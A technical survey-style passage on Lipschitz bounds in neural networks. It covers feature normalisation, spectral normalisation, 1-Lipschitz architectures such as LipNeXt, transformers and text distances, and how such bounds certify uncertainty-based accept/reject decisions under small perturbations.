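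An output of exactly zero is plausible enough to matter. For VOLTA, finding an input that gives zero means solving 256 equations in 3,072 pixel values, and a system with so many more unknowns than equations typically has either no solution or a whole surface of them. VOLTA's encoder includes layer normalisation, which tends to keep vectors from being short, but it then adds the shortcut, and two long vectors can cancel.

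In *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume the lower bound and call it idealised. They need it to hold at every normalisation layer, for all inputs and all weights under consideration.

Measuring r is harder than it looks. The shortest feature vector in a test set gives only an upper limit on r, because an untested input might have a shorter one. For a single prediction, though, a global r is unnecessary. If the perturbation has size at most ε, then

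‖h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖h(x)‖ − L_encoder · ε

With L_encoder = 1 and ε = 0.01, a feature vector of length 0.5 stays at least 0.49 long, so normalisation magnifies movements by a factor of at most 2.04. A vector of length 0.02 could shrink to 0.01, which raises the bound to 100. At length 0.01 or below, the perturbed vector could be zero, so there is no bound.

An engineer can also enforce a minimum length r for feature vectors. One way is to reject every input whose feature vector is shorter than r. A perturbation changes the length by at most L_encoder times the perturbation's size, so this check can also be certified. Another way is to append a coordinate fixed at r to every feature vector, which makes every vector at least r long without changing the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

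### Putting a floor under the length

The most common repair changes the division. Instead of v/‖v‖, the network computes

v / max(‖v‖, κ)

for a small positive constant κ. (Programmers usually call it ε, which here stands for the perturbation size.) This is exactly the projection onto the ball of radius κ, divided by κ. The geometric proof therefore applies to every vector, including zero, and the constant is 1/κ everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, normalises vectors this way with a default κ of 10⁻¹². That prevents division by zero, but a Lipschitz constant of 10¹² is no use as a guarantee.

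A larger κ makes the bound on the score's Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful, but it also changes the scores of short vectors. The table shows the toy classifier's score for the feature vector (0.04, 0.03), which has length 0.05. The last column gives the bound, L_encoder/(2τκ), with L_encoder = 1 and τ = 0.1.

| κ | Vector after division | Score | Bound for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
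| no floor | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.119 | none |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.269 | 50 |
| 0.5 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.505 | 10 |

For vectors shorter than κ, the floor acts like a higher temperature, κτ/‖v‖ instead of τ, so the prediction is still cat in all three rows. As the vector approaches zero, the probabilities become equal and the score rises to its maximum. This is sensible if short vectors come from unfamiliar inputs. If ordinary inputs also produce short vectors, their scores rise too, which can change how inputs are ranked and lead the system to reject correct predictions. If the network's reported probabilities use the same floor, the temperature would also need refitting.

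### Layer normalisation and batch normalisation

Many encoders contain normalisation layers of their own, which contribute to L_encoder. Layer normalisation subtracts from each entry of a vector the mean of all its entries, then divides by their standard deviation:

LN(v) = γ · (v − mean(v)) / √(var(v) + κ) + β

The learned gains γ and shifts β apply entry by entry. Without κ, the formula would have the same problem at vectors whose entries are all equal as scaling to unit length has at the zero vector.

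The extra-coordinate trick gives the constant. Let w be the vector after subtracting the mean, with N entries. Its variance is ‖w‖²/N, so the fraction equals

√N · w / √(‖w‖² + Nκ)

Before the gains are applied, layer normalisation outputs √N times the first N entries of the vector (w, √(Nκ)) scaled to unit length, where w is the input minus its mean. The longer vector has length at least √(Nκ), and subtracting the mean cannot increase distances, so the Lipschitz constant is at most √N/√(Nκ) = 1/√κ. With PyTorch's default κ of 10⁻⁵, layer normalisation can therefore magnify a change in its input by a factor of up to 316. Including the gains multiplies this bound by the largest gain in absolute value.

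The worst case occurs only when the entries are almost equal. If the variance is at least v₀, the same proof gives a constant of 1/√(v₀ + κ), which matches a lemma in *Power law graph attention* (2026). At a variance of 1 the constant is about 1, so a typical input may be barely magnified, even though the global bound has to allow a factor of 316. Two such layers in sequence multiply the product of constants by 100,000.

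*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) also gives 1/√κ. Other published bounds are valid but looser. Cheng and colleagues get 2/√κ because they add the sizes of two terms that partly cancel. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the maximum norm and gives N/√κ. Converting the Euclidean bound to that norm multiplies it by only √N, so for 256 features the result is sixteen times smaller than N/√κ.

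Batch normalisation treats each feature separately, using its mean and variance over many inputs. At test time these are fixed numbers from training. The layer multiplies feature i by γ_i/√(σ_i² + κ), where σ_i² is the stored variance, and adds a constant. Apart from that shift it is a linear map with a diagonal matrix, so nothing special happens near zero. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor,

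max_i |γ_i| / √(σ_i² + κ)

as Cheng and colleagues state. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the same formula without κ. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and a gain of 1 has a factor of 95. Than takes the square root of the sum of the squared factors instead, which is too large. For 256 features with variance 1 and no gains it gives about 16, although such a layer does little more than shift its input.

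In *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), networks diverged or failed to train when the constant was forced down to 1, so the final method caps it at a learned value.

During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the score of one image depends on the other images in its batch. A network left in that mode has no such simple bound. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of the map from a whole batch to its outputs can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves lengths. The proof uses two almost identical batches, one with linearly dependent columns and one whose columns are only just independent, and shows that normalisation magnifies the difference between them layer by layer.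 Than's proof that normalisation layers can shrink the constant exponentially assumes stored statistics and large variances.

### Do unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors?

Several papers report that unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors, which would make the bound weakest on the inputs that most need to be rejected. Training rewards long feature vectors because they produce large logits, and *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) argues that images unlike the training data activate the learned features less. It also warns that unrecognisable images can still activate them strongly. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, spread and maximum of a network's activations were higher for familiar images in most feature dimensions.

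Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that unfamiliar inputs do not always have shorter feature vectors. They compared feature lengths in a range of networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes, often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet's own images, while noise and other synthetic images tended to have shorter ones. Müller and Hein note that an earlier report of shorter vectors was based mostly on simple networks trained for unusually long. For modern image networks, the bound is therefore likely to be weakest on noise and blank images, and there is no general reason to expect it to be weaker on unfamiliar photographs.

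Normalisation also discards the feature vector's length, which could make detection worse if length helps to identify unfamiliar inputs. Müller and Hein tested this for the Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 42.5% of unfamiliar images on average. Scaling the features to unit length before computing the distance reduced that average to 34.9% and improved the results for 41 of the 44 networks.

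The detector had been making errors because of the feature vector's length. In one of the networks, SwinV2-B, it treated short vectors as familiar whatever the image. Halving the length of every unfamiliar feature vector made the detector accept all of them, and doubling it made the detector reject all of them. The detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, such as noise, with the original lengths and none after the vectors were scaled to unit length.

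The maximum softmax probability responds to the feature vector's length in the opposite way if the classifier does not normalise the vector. Short vectors then give small logits, nearly equal probabilities and a high uncertainty score. *GEODE* (2026) examines a training method that uses this effect by pushing the features of artificial unfamiliar inputs towards zero. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and similar images as the unfamiliar data, the method raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 3.8 points. It lowered the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score by 0.3 points and ruined scores based on length or Euclidean distance.

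Such training could backfire in a classifier like VOLTA, because scaling to unit length would remove the difference in length and leave only the direction, which a tiny perturbation can reverse when the vector is nearly zero. *T2FNorm* (2023) avoids this by normalising features during training but not when scoring inputs for unfamiliarity. It argues that normalising during scoring makes unfamiliar features resemble familiar ones.

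Whether the feature vector's length is worth keeping therefore depends on the network and the score. An engineer can check by computing the length's AUROC on held-out familiar and unfamiliar images. If the length separates the two groups, the system can use it as a second score. Its Lipschitz constant is at most L_encoder, with no division by r.

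## How large is the constant in a real network, and can spectral-norm constraints control it?

The bound on the prototype classifier's score, L_encoder/(2τr), also depends on L_encoder, which was set to 1 in the examples so far. In ordinary trained image networks, computable upper bounds on this constant run into the millions, and actual slopes can exceed 100. Limiting the spectral norm of every layer can lower the constant, but the usual method has several gaps. Networks with a guaranteed constant of 1 have become much more accurate in recent years, but they are still less accurate than ordinary networks on large datasets.

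### Upper bounds and observed slopes

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of all its linear layers. Many activation functions, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1 and so don't change the product. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated this product for several trained networks, along with an improved bound they call SeqLip. They also searched for the steepest slope in each network, and the steepest they found gives a lower bound.

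| Network | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two input numbers | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two input numbers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 4 layers, convolutional, handwritten digits | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10 layers, convolutional, handwritten digits | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet, a 2012 network for photographs | 36,200,000 | 5,450,000 | not measured |

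With only two input numbers, a fine grid covers the whole input space, so the steepest slope found is close to the true constant. The product for the ten-layer network is therefore about 1,100 times too large. For the digit networks, the search probably missed steeper points, and the true constant could be anywhere in a wide range. SeqLip uses a heuristic search for the larger networks, so those figures are estimates, not guaranteed bounds.

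The product is loose because the layers' directions of greatest stretch rarely line up, and a ReLU makes alignment harder. Near any given input it acts as a switch, passing a number on unchanged or setting it to zero, so the slope of the whole network is a product of matrices

M_K D_{K−1} M_{K−1} … D_1 M_1

where the M's are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The product bound is exact only if every D turns the output direction that one layer stretches most into the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux showed that for two random directions in a space of high dimension, the best possible setting of the switches achieves an overlap of only 1/π, or about 0.32. If each layer had one dominant direction, unrelated to that of the next layer, the product for ten layers would be too large by a factor of π⁹, or about 30,000. Real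 layers are less extreme, and SeqLip, which exploits this effect, improved the bound for the ten-layer digit network by a factor of 5.4.

A network with a single hidden layer of n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest slope among the patterns that occur. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. They started from a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising Σ(h_i · σ)² over vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1, and constructed a single-hidden-layer network whose Lipschitz constant gives this maximum.

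Brau and colleagues tracked the margin between the top two logits of a ResNet-56 from one CIFAR-10 image towards the nearest decision boundary. The margin fell from 10.2 to 0 over a distance of about 0.07, a third of the distance an image moves when every pixel value changes by one display step. The average slope was therefore about 146. Since the margin changes at most √2 times as fast as the logits, the Lipschitz constant of the logits is at least 103.

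The same path gives a lower bound on the uncertainty score's Lipschitz constant. With ten classes and τ = 1, a margin of 10.2 means the score is below 0.0004. At the boundary, two classes tie for the largest probability, so the score is at least 0.5. This increase along the path means the constant is at least about 7. For the prototype classifier with τ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, an encoder constant of 100 would give an upper bound of 1,000 on the score's constant, which would not rule out any score after a perturbation of size 0.0009.

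### What semidefinite and local methods recover

Tighter bounds use more information about the activation functions. Suppose a network has one input and two ReLUs, a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x), and outputs a₁ + a₂ = |x|. Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

LipSDP, a method from 2019 that Luo and colleagues review, starts from the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and no further. Write Δ for the change in a quantity between two inputs. If z is the input to a ReLU and a its output, then Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0. Adding twice this quantity for each ReLU gives

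(Δa₁ + Δa₂)² ≤ (Δa₁ + Δa₂)² + 2Δa₁(Δx − Δa₁) + 2Δa₂(−Δx − Δa₂)

With D = Δa₁ − Δa₂, the right-hand side simplifies to 2DΔx − D², which is never more than (Δx)². The output therefore changes by at most |Δx|, so the bound equals the true constant, 1. In a larger network, a solver finds the weights on the ReLUs' inequalities that make the final bound as small as possible. This is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of neurons.

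LipSDP can still be loose. If the same network outputs a₁ − a₂, which equals x, the true constant is again 1 but LipSDP gives 2. Its inequalities allow both ReLUs to be on at once, which never happens in this network.

Local methods can exclude such impossible combinations. For x between 2 and 4, the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so the slope is exactly 1. Fast-Lip, another method in Luo and colleagues' review, calculates the range each neuron's input can take within a given distance of x. It fixes the switches whose ranges lie entirely on one side of zero and allows for every setting of the rest. LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact local constant of a ReLU network in the norms it supports, but it is practical only for small networks. CLEVER samples slopes near x and statistically extrapolates to the largest one. It works on large networks, but its result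 is an estimate, not a proven bound.

### Spectral normalisation step by step

An engineer can limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training instead of measuring it afterwards. Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators. The method divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, which makes the layer's constant about 1.

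The estimate comes from power iteration. The procedure keeps a vector u of length 1 and repeats two operations:

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate of the spectral norm is uᵀWv, which equals ‖Wv‖. The network then uses W divided by this estimate. Because weights change little from one training step to the next, PyTorch's built-in version reuses u and v from the previous step and by default runs only one round per step.

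The cat, dog and bird matrix from the first section has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, −1) and a spectral norm of 1.5. Starting from v = (1, 0), power iteration gives the estimates in the second column below.

| Updates | Power iteration | Spectral norm after dividing by it | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.118 | 1.342 | 1.803 |
| 1 | 1.303 | 1.151 | 1.569 |
| 2 | 1.443 | 1.040 | 1.507 |
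| 3 | 1.487 | 1.008 | 1.500 |

Every estimate of the spectral norm is too small, because the norm is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all unit vectors v and the estimate uses one particular v. Luo and colleagues mistakenly call the estimate an upper bound in one passage. Dividing W by an estimate that is too small leaves the layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1, and an excess of 1% per layer grows to 64% over fifty layers. The estimate converges slowly when the second-largest stretching factor of W is close to the largest.

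For a certificate, the direction of this error matters more than its size. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis by Tobler and colleagues of GloRo, a program that certifies networks using such estimates. Tobler and colleagues exploited its errors to make it certify a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks found too many adversarial examples within the certified distance for that figure to be true. Gram iteration, the last column of the table, avoids the problem because it approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly squares the matrix WᵀW, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the matching root of that number.

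### Gaps in the usual implementation

**Convolutions.** A convolutional layer applies one small kernel at every position of an image. PyTorch's spectral normalisation flattens the kernel into a matrix and normalises that matrix, which describes the kernel's effect on a single patch and does not account for overlap between patches. For example, a single-channel 3×3 kernel with all nine entries equal to 1/3 flattens to a row of norm 1, so normalisation does not change it. Yet when the layer is applied to a uniform image, it triples every pixel away from the border. In general, a layer with a k×k kernel can have a norm k times that of the flattened matrix, because each pixel appears in up to k² patches. The product of the norms of sixteen 3×3 layers could therefore be as large as 3¹⁶, about 43 million, even after every flattened kernel has been normalised to 1.

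Power iteration also works on the convolution itself. It needs the product MᵀMx, where M is the layer's matrix. Scaman and Virmaux noticed that for a linear layer f, this product is the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², which any deep learning library can compute without writing out M.

Engineers often allow each layer a spectral norm above 1 because a stricter limit reduces accuracy. Only the product of the layers' norms bounds the score, and a limit of 2 per layer allows that product to reach about a million over twenty layers.

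If batch normalisation follows a convolution, dividing the convolution's weights by 10 also divides the standard deviations of its outputs by 10. Batch normalisation then divides by these smaller standard deviations, which cancels the change. A spectral-norm constraint on the convolution therefore has no effect, apart from that of the small constant κ. A valid bound has to include batch normalisation's own Lipschitz constant in the product.

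**Residual connections.** A residual block outputs x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant α, the triangle inequality gives the block a constant of at most 1 + α, and g(x) = αx reaches that bound. With α = 1, sixteen blocks could multiply distances by 2¹⁶ = 65,536 even though each g stays within its limit of 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the same rule extends to more complicated connections, where the bound is the product of the constants along each path from input to output, summed over all paths.

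Scaling down the correction lowers the bound. LipsFormer, a transformer design from 2023, multiplies the correction by a learned factor that starts between 0.1 and 0.2. At those values, sixteen blocks with 1-Lipschitz corrections have a bound between 4.6 and 18.5, but the factor can grow during training. With N blocks of the form x + g(x)/N, where g is 1-Lipschitz, the bound is (1 + 1/N)^N, which stays below 2.72 for any N.

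**Activation functions.** GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in transformers, has a maximum slope of about 1.13. Twelve GELU layers therefore multiply the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants by 4.3. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) removes this factor by dividing GELU's output by 1.1289.

**Weight decay.** Most training already includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With AdamW, the most common optimiser, this gives no explicit bound on the spectral norm, because nothing limits the spectral norm of each update. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it does. A Muon update has spectral norm at most η, the learning rate, and weight decay with parameter λ first multiplies the weights by 1 − λη. If the old norm is at most 1/λ, the new one is at most

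(1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ

So λ = 0.1 limits every layer to a norm of 10. This limit is explicit but too large to be useful in a deep network. Newhouse and colleagues also combined Muon with a method that directly caps the large stretching factors of each matrix. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way reached 45% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, measured in a rescaled spectral norm. A network trained with AdamW and weight decay reached the same accuracy with a bound of 7,619.

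### Networks with a constant of 1

A 1-Lipschitz network closes these gaps by design, since every part of it has a constant of at most 1. The best building block is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. Ordinary spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest stretching factor. That factor becomes 1, but directions with smaller factors shrink, and after many layers most differences between inputs have nearly vanished. A stack of orthogonal layers preserves these differences, and its product bound is exact.

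Brau and colleagues distinguish methods by when they impose the constraint. *Parseval networks*, from 2017, add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix but never guarantees that it gets there. Later designs compute W from unconstrained parameters through a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2×2 matrix θ whose off-diagonal entries differ by a, W is a rotation by the angle a, so training can change the angle freely without ever changing a length. Convolutions need more work. A Fourier transform turns a convolution with wrap-around borders into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and the network then makes each of those matrices orthogonal.

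*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead keeps the matrices orthogonal through the optimiser. Each training step multiplies W by a small rotation, which a few terms of the exponential series approximate well. After each full pass through the training data, the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors. The computation was light enough to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

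Hu and colleagues also avoid convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after the shift.

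The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU has a constant of 1, but it discards the differences between negative numbers by mapping them all to zero. In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups. With groups of two, (3, 5) becomes (5, 3) and (5, 3) stays the same. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector and of every gradient passed back through it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* uses this activation in its ImageNet model. Hu and colleagues take the absolute value of some of the channels, which also preserves these lengths.

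Residual connections can also keep a constant of 1. A layer known as CPL computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

Its slope at any input is the matrix I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀDW, where D again contains zeros and ones. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the slope matrix lie between −1 and 1. The bound of 1 + α does not apply because the layer subtracts the correction in this form.

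### Accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks

The standard measure for these networks is certified accuracy at a distance ε, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably doesn't change within that distance. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the proof only requires checking that the top logit exceeds the second by more than √2ε. Hu and colleagues compared several designs on CIFAR-10. In the table, Cayley and BRONet are networks with orthogonal layers, and AOL uses layers that become nearly orthogonal during training.

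| Network | Added generated images | Accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

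The best of these networks is almost as accurate as Gogulapati's ordinary ResNet-18, which classified 92.9% of the same test set correctly. But it needed 512 million parameters, more than forty times as many as a ResNet-18, and many artificial training images. More training data reliably improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%.

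On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. The best earlier network in the comparison, a BRONet from 2025, reached 52.3% and 40.7%. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% accuracy, so these networks lose a lot of accuracy. A second LipNeXt, trained for ε = 1, reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

These distances are small. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by one display step (1/255) gives a distance of 0.217, which is larger than the radius of 36/255 (0.141). For a 224×224 colour image, the same change gives a distance of 1.52, which is larger than even ε = 1.

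### Does the constraint cause the loss of accuracy?

In 2022, Béthune and colleagues argued in *Pay attention to your loss* that the training loss and its temperature, more than the Lipschitz constraint, determine the balance between accuracy and robustness. Their argument relies on the observation, which Newhouse and colleagues repeat, that dividing the logits of any classifier with constant L by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. The certified distances also stay the same, because the margin and the constant shrink by the same factor. Limiting the constant to 1 therefore doesn't rule out any set of predictions that a network with a larger constant could make.

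The limit does change how the usual training loss, cross-entropy, behaves. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. Suppose two images of different classes are 1 apart and the decision boundary runs midway between them. Each image is 0.5 from the boundary, so with 1-Lipschitz logits its margin can be at most 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. With two classes and a temperature of 1, the softmax then gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.67, and the loss stays at 0.40 or more even though both predictions are right. Training can reduce the average loss further by increasing the margins of easier images, even if this misclassifies some difficult ones. At a temperature of 0.05, the same margin gives a probability above 0.999999. The loss is then so close to zero that enlarging the margin would barely reduce it, and training can concentrate on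 the remaining errors.

Brau and colleagues report the corresponding pattern in practice, with higher temperatures improving certified accuracy at large distances and lowering ordinary accuracy. Many training methods also subtract an offset, typically √2ε, from the correct class's logit, so the loss becomes small only when that logit exceeds the others by more than the offset. Hu and colleagues' two ImageNet networks also fit the argument. Both are 1-Lipschitz and share an architecture, but the one trained for the larger distance was 16 points less accurate.

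Networks with GroupSort and suitable residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, which supports the claim that the constraint itself does little to limit performance. No such theorem is known for functions with several outputs, and training may not find a good network even if one exists. LipNeXt improved steadily as it grew, which suggests that earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were limited by their size and training methods as well as by their loss.

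A low softmax temperature τ can make an uncertainty score steep even when the network is 1-Lipschitz. One minus the maximum softmax probability has a Lipschitz constant of √2/4 with respect to the scaled logits. With 1-Lipschitz logits, the score's constant is therefore √2/(4τ), which is 7.1 at τ = 0.05.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. Their central operation, dot-product attention, replaces each token with a weighted average over all of them. The weights are the softmax of dot products between tokens that have been multiplied by learned matrices. Since the tokens affect both the weights and the values being averaged, the slope of attention depends on how large the tokens are.

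Three one-dimensional tokens show the problem. Let them be a, R and −R, and let all learned matrices equal 1. The first output is the average of the three tokens with weights proportional to exp(a²), exp(aR) and exp(−aR). At a = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in a shifts weight from −R to R, and the slope of the output is

2R²/3 + 1/3

The slope is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. R can be arbitrarily large, so attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

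Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens have bounded norm. Most transformers ensure this by applying layer normalisation before each attention layer. Luo and colleagues review several bounds on the constant, and the tighter ones grow with the square of the input's size and the square root of the number of tokens. Replacing the dot product with minus the squared distance between tokens makes attention Lipschitz for inputs of any size, though the constant still grows with the length of the sequence.

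Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with an enforced Lipschitz bound by capping the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention dot products, and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of x and g(x). The models had 145 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The table gives their accuracy at predicting the next token of internet text. The bounds use a norm that takes the root mean square of each token's entries, then the largest value over all tokens.

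| Model | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

To match the baseline, the constrained model needed a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A bound that large gives no useful guarantee about any score, but the true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the baseline, which suggests that real text is far from the worst case. On a much easier task, predicting characters in Shakespeare's plays, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. For image classification, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

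### Distances between texts

Even a small constant would be less useful for text than for images. A language model represents each input token by a fixed vector, its embedding, and the Lipschitz bound limits how much the output changes per unit of distance between embeddings. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts as an image can, because changing a token replaces one fixed vector with another. If the closest two embeddings in the vocabulary are 0.5 apart, a guarantee for all perturbations up to 0.1 covers only the original text.

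Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of how much the wording has changed. Adding a word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position, so almost every row of the input changes. Conversely, words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

A better way to measure changes in wording is the Levenshtein distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a method that trains convolutional text classifiers to be 1-Lipschitz in this distance. A single run of the classifier is then enough to certify that its prediction will not change under a stated number of edits. But a few edits can change the meaning of a text considerably. Inserting two characters turns "safe" into "unsafe", and a classifier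 that judges safety should then change its answer.

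## What does the bound guarantee about decisions and rankings under small perturbations?

If L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of an uncertainty score, a perturbation of size ε can change the score by at most Lε. It cannot change an accept or reject decision if the score is more than Lε from the threshold. Perturbing both inputs in a pair by ε cannot reverse their order if their scores differ by more than 2Lε. For the prototype classifier, whose constant is 10, these rules guarantee nothing at the distances researchers usually test. Applying the same argument to the logits instead of the score gives much stronger guarantees for confident predictions.

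### Accept and reject decisions

The system accepts a prediction when u(x) ≤ t, so its decision at x cannot change when

|u(x) − t| > Lε

Each input has a certified radius of |u(x) − t|/L. With t = 0.3 and L = 2, an input that scores 0.1 has a radius of 0.1, and one that scores 0.28 has a radius of only 0.01.

In use, the system has only the image it receives, which may already contain a perturbation. The certificate still works because the Lipschitz inequality is symmetric. If the received image's score is more than Lε from the threshold, the system would have made the same decision on the original.

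Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, state the same rule for any limit on the change in the score, whether or not it comes from a Lipschitz constant. Their score is the entropy of the class probabilities. If p and q are the probabilities before and after a perturbation, and δ is half the sum of the absolute changes, then

|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ δ ln(K − 1) + h(δ)

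where K is the number of classes and h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). For ten classes and δ = 0.1, the entropy can change by at most 0.545, about a quarter of its maximum of 2.303. This is not a Lipschitz bound, because h is infinitely steep at δ = 0, but it still certifies any decision whose entropy is further than that from the threshold.

### The distance between accepted inputs with different labels

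The label can change even when the decision to accept does not. For example, a system could accept x as a cat and a nearby x′ as a dog. If the uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, a threshold below 1/2 prevents this when x and x′ are close enough.

Suppose the system accepts input a as a cat and input b as a dog. On the straight line from a to b, the probabilities change continuously, so at some point m cat ties with another class for the largest probability. Two equal probabilities cannot both exceed 1/2, so u(m) ≥ 1/2. But u(a) ≤ t, so the score rises by at least 1/2 − t between a and m, which takes a distance of at least (1/2 − t)/L. The same holds between m and b. Since m lies on the line, the two distances add up:

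‖a − b‖ ≥ (1 − 2t)/L

With L = 2 and t = 0.3, accepted inputs with different labels are at least 0.2 apart, separated by a band of rejected inputs at least that thick. Raising t makes the band thinner. At t = 1/2, the guaranteed thickness is zero and a two-class system accepts every input.

The proof requires the probabilities to be continuous along the whole line. Scaling features to unit length breaks this continuity at the zero vector unless the divisor is kept above a positive minimum.

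The proof also requires the score to be high at every tie. Entropy meets this requirement because no probability exceeds 1/2 at a tie, so the entropy there is at least ln 2. An entropy threshold t below ln 2 therefore gives a thickness of 2(ln 2 − t)/L. The distance to the nearest training image can be small at a tie, because a training image can lie right beside it, so the proof does not cover that score.

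Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built such a band into the network itself. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra output that means "reject". If j is the class with the largest logit, this output equals the largest value of

z_i + (K_i + K_j)ε

over the other classes i, where K_i is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i. The network predicts j only if z_j exceeds the extra output, which means that no perturbation of size ε can change the label. Two accepted inputs with different labels must then be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. During training, "reject" is never the right answer, which pushes the training images out of the band. With two classes and equal constants, GloRo's rule is the same as a threshold on the softmax score, since both reject whenever the margin between the logits is too small.

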